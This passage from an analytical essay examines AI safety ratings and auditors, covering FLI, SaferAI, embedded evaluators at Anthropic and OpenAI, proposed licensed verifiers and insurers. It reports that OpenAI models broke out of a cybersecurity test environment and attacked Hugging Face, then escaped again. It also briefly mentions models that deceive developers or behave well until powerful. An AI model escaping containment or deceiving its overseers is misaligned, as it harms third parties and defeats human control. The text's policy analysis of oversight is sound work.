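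The raters did not work independently either. SaferAI carried out the analysis for FLI's Safety Frameworks domain in July 2025, FLI drew on AI Lab Watch's tracker of safety research, and all three relied heavily on the same public documents. Semafor reported that the FLI and SaferAI studies aligned, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) called SaferAI's findings similar to its own, which a reader could easily mistake for two separate confirmations. The borrowed analysis did not decide FLI's ranking, because the five companies stay in the same order without Safety Frameworks in the average. The shared documents are the bigger concern, since all three raters miss anything those documents omit.

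The raters disagree most clearly about Meta and Google DeepMind, mostly because SaferAI grades only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to model how harms could occur and more detailed commitments to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also count research and testing, where Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment and Meta 1%. FLI gave both companies a D+ for their frameworks alone. Google DeepMind told TIME that the July reports did not take all of its safety work into account, which was certainly true of SaferAI's report.

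Closer agreement would not show that the raters were right. Moody's and S&P agreed on AAA for many of the mortgage securities that later failed. AI raters could similarly agree on wrong ratings if they all relied on misleading reports from the developers themselves.

### Documents and conduct

xAI's score from SaferAI rose from 0% in October 2024 to 18% in July 2025, the largest gain of any company. SaferAI had changed its method in between, but xAI had also written a draft safety framework. In the same month xAI released Grok 4 without the expected model card, or report on test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, released in August 2025, left the thresholds out.

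xAI was not alone. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model earlier that year without sharing safety information, which SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called an "egregious failure" in the TIME article.

The Future of Life Institute's grades can also rise while companies' commitments weaken. Between July 2025 and July 2026, its grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C to B- for Anthropic, from C to C+ for OpenAI, from D+ to C for Google DeepMind and from D+ to C- for Meta. Yet the July 2026 edition also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

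The higher grades have some basis, since the companies published fuller frameworks, and part of the review panel had changed. But the grades rose as the companies weakened their pledges to stop, which are arguably the most important part of a framework in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat when a company publishes neither a log of changes nor the reasons for them. FLI itself describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

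### Do ratings change what companies do?

FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey FLI sends to companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said that companies showed little interest at first, but more than half now answer it. This is weak evidence because Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, he named no decision that changed, and companies earn credit in the index for answering the survey.

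A better test is whether companies followed FLI's advice. In July 2025 FLI listed improvements that it said would take relatively modest effort. It asked Z.ai, then known as Zhipu AI, to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit, and DeepSeek to write one. A year later neither had published a framework. FLI also asked xAI to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but xAI's grade for Safety Frameworks fell from D+ to D. Meta, which FLI had urged to do more risk assessment, raised its grade in that domain from D to D+.

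However, FLI's grades may have had no effect on Meta's improvement. FLI notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, so the law explains the change at least as well. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare graded developers with ungraded ones that face the same laws, or see internal records of why a company changed its policy.

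A rating that influences companies may not make them safer. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon warn that disagreement between raters sends companies mixed signals about what to improve, and that an executive may optimise for one rating while neglecting the conduct it is meant to measure. Google DeepMind could raise its SaferAI score by changing "may" to "will" throughout its framework, but the public would benefit only if the company kept those promises.

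### What an outcome check would need

Events at OpenAI in 2026 came close to testing a safety rating against outcomes. FLI's July edition, which used evidence gathered up to 3 June, ranked the company first in Risk Assessment for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had broken out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI then upgraded its test security, but in September it paused training for a second time after its agents escaped again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

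The Risk Assessment grade may still have been right, because that domain covers whether a company looks for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI was looking for them when containment failed. A company that runs few of these tests has fewer chances to fail in this way, and one that also keeps its failures quiet looks even safer. FLI's most relevant indicator, on internal monitoring and control, is in the Existential Safety domain, where OpenAI had a D+. That low grade fits what happened, but no company scored higher in the domain, so it did not indicate that OpenAI was more likely than others to have such an accident.

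Testing the ratings against incidents would require raters to decide in advance which events count and how serious each one is. Every developer would have to report these events, probably under a legal duty, because otherwise the most secretive would look best. Someone would have to adjust the counts for how much testing and deployment each company does. The original grades would also have to stay on record, because revising them later could make them look more predictive than they were, as Refinitiv's changes to its past scores appeared to do.

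Even then, catastrophes would be too rare to show whether the grades were right. Suppose five well-graded developers each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, and four badly graded ones each had a 5% chance. Over ten years, the first group would average half a catastrophe and the second group two. But the second group would still have about a one in eight chance of having none, and the grades would then look worthless even though they were right. Moody's, by contrast, gave its top grade to so many mortgage securities that anyone could measure their failure rate precisely.

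Raters could count smaller events, such as containment failures and near misses, which happen more often than large accidents. But they would be assuming that companies with many small accidents are also the most likely to have a large one. Broken promises are the easiest to count because many of them are public. For example, anyone can check whether a company published a model card when it released a model. Raters would need to allow for how demanding each promise was, since a company can avoid breaking promises by making few or easy ones. They would also need clearer promises, because Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording in current frameworks makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

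## Who chooses and pays the assessors of AI companies, and does it matter?

Nobody can yet check AI safety grades against outcomes, so people who use the grades have to judge the assessors partly by the assessors' incentives. Before 2008, the banks that sold mortgage securities both chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. FLI and SaferAI do not have this arrangement with the companies they grade, but other assessors of AI companies come closer to it. Several research groups now work inside AI companies as evaluators, with the companies' permission. Some American bills would create government-licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that AI developers would hire to certify them against safety standards. A rival proposal would give the job to liability insurers.

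| Assessor | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who grants access | What an error costs the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's on mortgage securities, 2006 | The bank selling them | The bank | The bank | Reputation, with little legal liability |
| FLI | FLI | FLI | Nobody, apart from a voluntary survey | Reputation |
| SaferAI | SaferAI | SaferAI | Nobody | Reputation |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Donors or the developer, which often supplies computing | The developer | The developer | Reputation |
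| Licensed IVO (proposed) | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, under a legal duty | Reputation and perhaps its licence |
| Liability insurer (proposed) | The developer, through premiums | The developer | The developer, as a condition of cover | Claims, up to the insurer's capital |

### The nonprofit raters' other ties

FLI and SaferAI do not sell their grades to the companies they rate, so they cannot win business by being generous. They do have other ties. SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses this, and the high rank may not reflect favouritism, since a company advised by the people who wrote the marking scheme should do well on it. The score alone cannot show whether SaferAI was also lenient, but SaferAI publishes notes on every criterion, so readers can check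 its reasoning.

FLI campaigns on AI policy, and its index gives credit for agreeing with it. One indicator in the Future of Life Institute index records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which FLI organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another records whether the company answered FLI's own survey. These are two of the ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add

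4.0 / (10 × 6) = 0.07

to a company's overall score. That is very little, but xAI, which did not answer the survey, missed a D- by 0.05. Z.ai, which did answer, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Because reviewers choose their own weights, outsiders cannot tell whether the survey decided either result.

FLI says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but reviewers can still have strong commitments. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator tracks how companies engage with such regulation. A company that rejects FLI's politics has some reason to discount that indicator, but much less reason to discount a finding that it has published no safety framework.

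### Access and its conditions

Because FLI and SaferAI work without the companies' permission, they see little beyond what the companies choose to publish. Evaluators inside the companies see more, but the companies largely set the terms of their access.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms it offered outside assessors a year ago. OpenAI offered them all payment or free use of its models, which some declined, and never made payment depend on the results. But it reviewed and approved what they published. Its sample contracts also treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an assessor might need permission to disclose them to readers.

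In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its standard of independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Donations fund METR, although it accepts free model use from AI companies. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

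Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic let METR disclose the redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind its conclusions.

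METR had weaker rights in its earlier work, but less was redacted. Anthropic could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report. An evaluator with deeper access learns more secrets that may need to be redacted, so a better-informed report can be harder for outsiders to check.

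Evaluators also depend on the company for continued access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers take part voluntarily and that access to future models depends on good relations, which may push assessors to soften their findings. This pressure can affect evaluators even if the company doesn't pay them. John Moody did not have this problem in 1909, because he could rate railroads from their public accounts.

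So far METR has been willing to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement was real but fairly mild. An evaluator whose finding could stop a profitable launch would be under much more pressure.

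OpenAI's newer terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. In November 2026 it announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the conditions for its six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for its computing, approves each member of its staff and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

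Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

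OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A ban on assessment fees would not address that kind of tie.

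### Certifiers that developers would hire

Under the IVO model, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants, and licensed bodies compete for developers' business. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues for a version he calls "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date, while competing specialists could keep the standards current.

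Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes how far this had got by late July 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives that month, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. These would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.
- Connecticut passed a law in the spring that sets up a pilot lasting several years, with up to five approved IVOs. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
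- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. It failed in this year's session.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

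The Connecticut law and SB 813 both attach a legal benefit to a private body's approval. Financial regulators did the same when they wrote investment-grade ratings into their rules.

### Weil's argument from credit ratings

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that IVOs would repeat the agencies' failure. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs that certify them.
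2. An IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade gently, and developers can shop for one that does.
3. Competition among IVOs therefore rewards leniency, although supporters expect it to improve standards.
4. A liability shield makes this worse, because a developer then has reason to do whatever earns the shield and less reason to reduce risk in other ways.
5. Customers will not demand strict certification, because much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on other people.

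He concludes that someone who loses money when a certificate turns out to be wrong should do the certifying.

Most of this depends on how much fees bias an assessor's judgement. Fees had only a small effect on corporate bond ratings in the 1970s, but probably a much larger one on ratings of mortgage securities, where a few banks provided most of the agencies' business. AI certification would be more like the mortgage market. FLI grades only nine companies, and the FRONTIER Act would apply only to the largest developers, so an IVO that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. This strengthens Weil's case, although he does not make the point himself.

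Defenders of the model reply that the government can revoke the licence of any IVO that grades too easily. Weil answers that this would require a public body with the expertise to question technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, he says, there would be little reason to hand verification to private firms.

That answer seems too quick, because checking a sample of an IVO's work should take fewer experts than regulating every developer directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American nonprofit that oversees the auditors of public companies. (Weil, Ball and a representative of Fathom are among the paper's many co-authors, though co-authors do not necessarily endorse all of it.) Such a body would catch skipped tests and missing records more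 easily than it would catch lenient judgements.

The defenders' favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products and is widely trusted even though manufacturers pay for the testing. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. He argues that the arrangement still works now that manufacturers pay because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would hurt, so they want a mark they can rely on.

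UL shows that a certifier can be paid by the companies whose products it certifies and stay reliable, so the central question is who gets hurt when a product fails. UL's conditions hold for some AI risks. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, has good reason to want a strict certificate. But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was Hugging Face, not the customer whose purchase would have paid for the certificate.

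Weil accepts that IVOs would also worry about their reputations and licences, but predicts that pressure from developers would outweigh both concerns. The prediction is based on other industries because IVOs have no record in AI. Connecticut's pilot could provide some evidence if someone outside the IVOs rechecks their work.

### Would insurers do better?

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with the insurer assessing their safety. The insurer would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. It would monitor the developer throughout the policy and could make cover depend on fixing a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to decide which models were safe. Weil points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund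 and which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian, even though the pedestrian did not buy the car.

A lack of past claims need not prevent this. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any loss history, and nuclear insurance pools formed in 1957 to cover reactors that had never melted down. Weil would have insurers price policies each year using evidence such as safety tests and how widely a company deploys its models, and charge more where that evidence is limited. A major new training run would trigger a new assessment.

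The proposal is weakest for catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $50 billion to pay claims, and a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster as costly as COVID-19, which Weil puts at $16 trillion for the United States. The expected harm each year is

0.001 × $16 trillion = $16 billion,

but the insurer's own expected loss is only

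0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

A premium based on the insurer's losses would reflect only about 1/320 of the danger. Weil concedes that for a risk like this, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. The developer also chooses its insurer, so it could pick one that ignored the risk.

Having money at stake does not guarantee good judgement either. Before 2008 the insurer AIG put its own capital behind the safest tranches of CDOs, and it needed a government rescue when they fell in value. Weil himself says that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification.

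He would therefore add other measures for extreme risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public regulators would monitor the risks that premiums do not reflect. All developers might share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses.

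Weil also expects the precautions that reduce ordinary insurance claims to reduce catastrophic risk. That is plausible for protection against model theft and for containment during tests. It is less convincing for precautions against a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great harm, because such a model would produce few small claims for an insurer to learn from.

### Levies and random assignment

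Money for assessments could also come from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to raise it, including a levy on the whole industry, a pool run by a regulator and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI, so even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of that workforce. But they do not recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Under a levy, developers could still shop for favorable ratings if they chose their own assessors, because the fund would pay whichever assessor they picked.

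The best evidence on changing both who chooses auditors and who pays them comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

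Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests that accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour.

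The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a lot, and AI safety has few equivalents. An engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Repeat checks would work better on narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or how often a monitoring system catches a planted attack.

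Random assignment would also require developers to admit people they had not chosen. OpenAI currently vets every Transluce employee who enters its offices, partly for security, and it would probably want to keep that right. A law could have a regulator choose the organisation and let developers object to individual assessors on stated grounds. The FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to accept an audit, so lawmakers could keep its licensed IVOs and change only who assigns and pays them.
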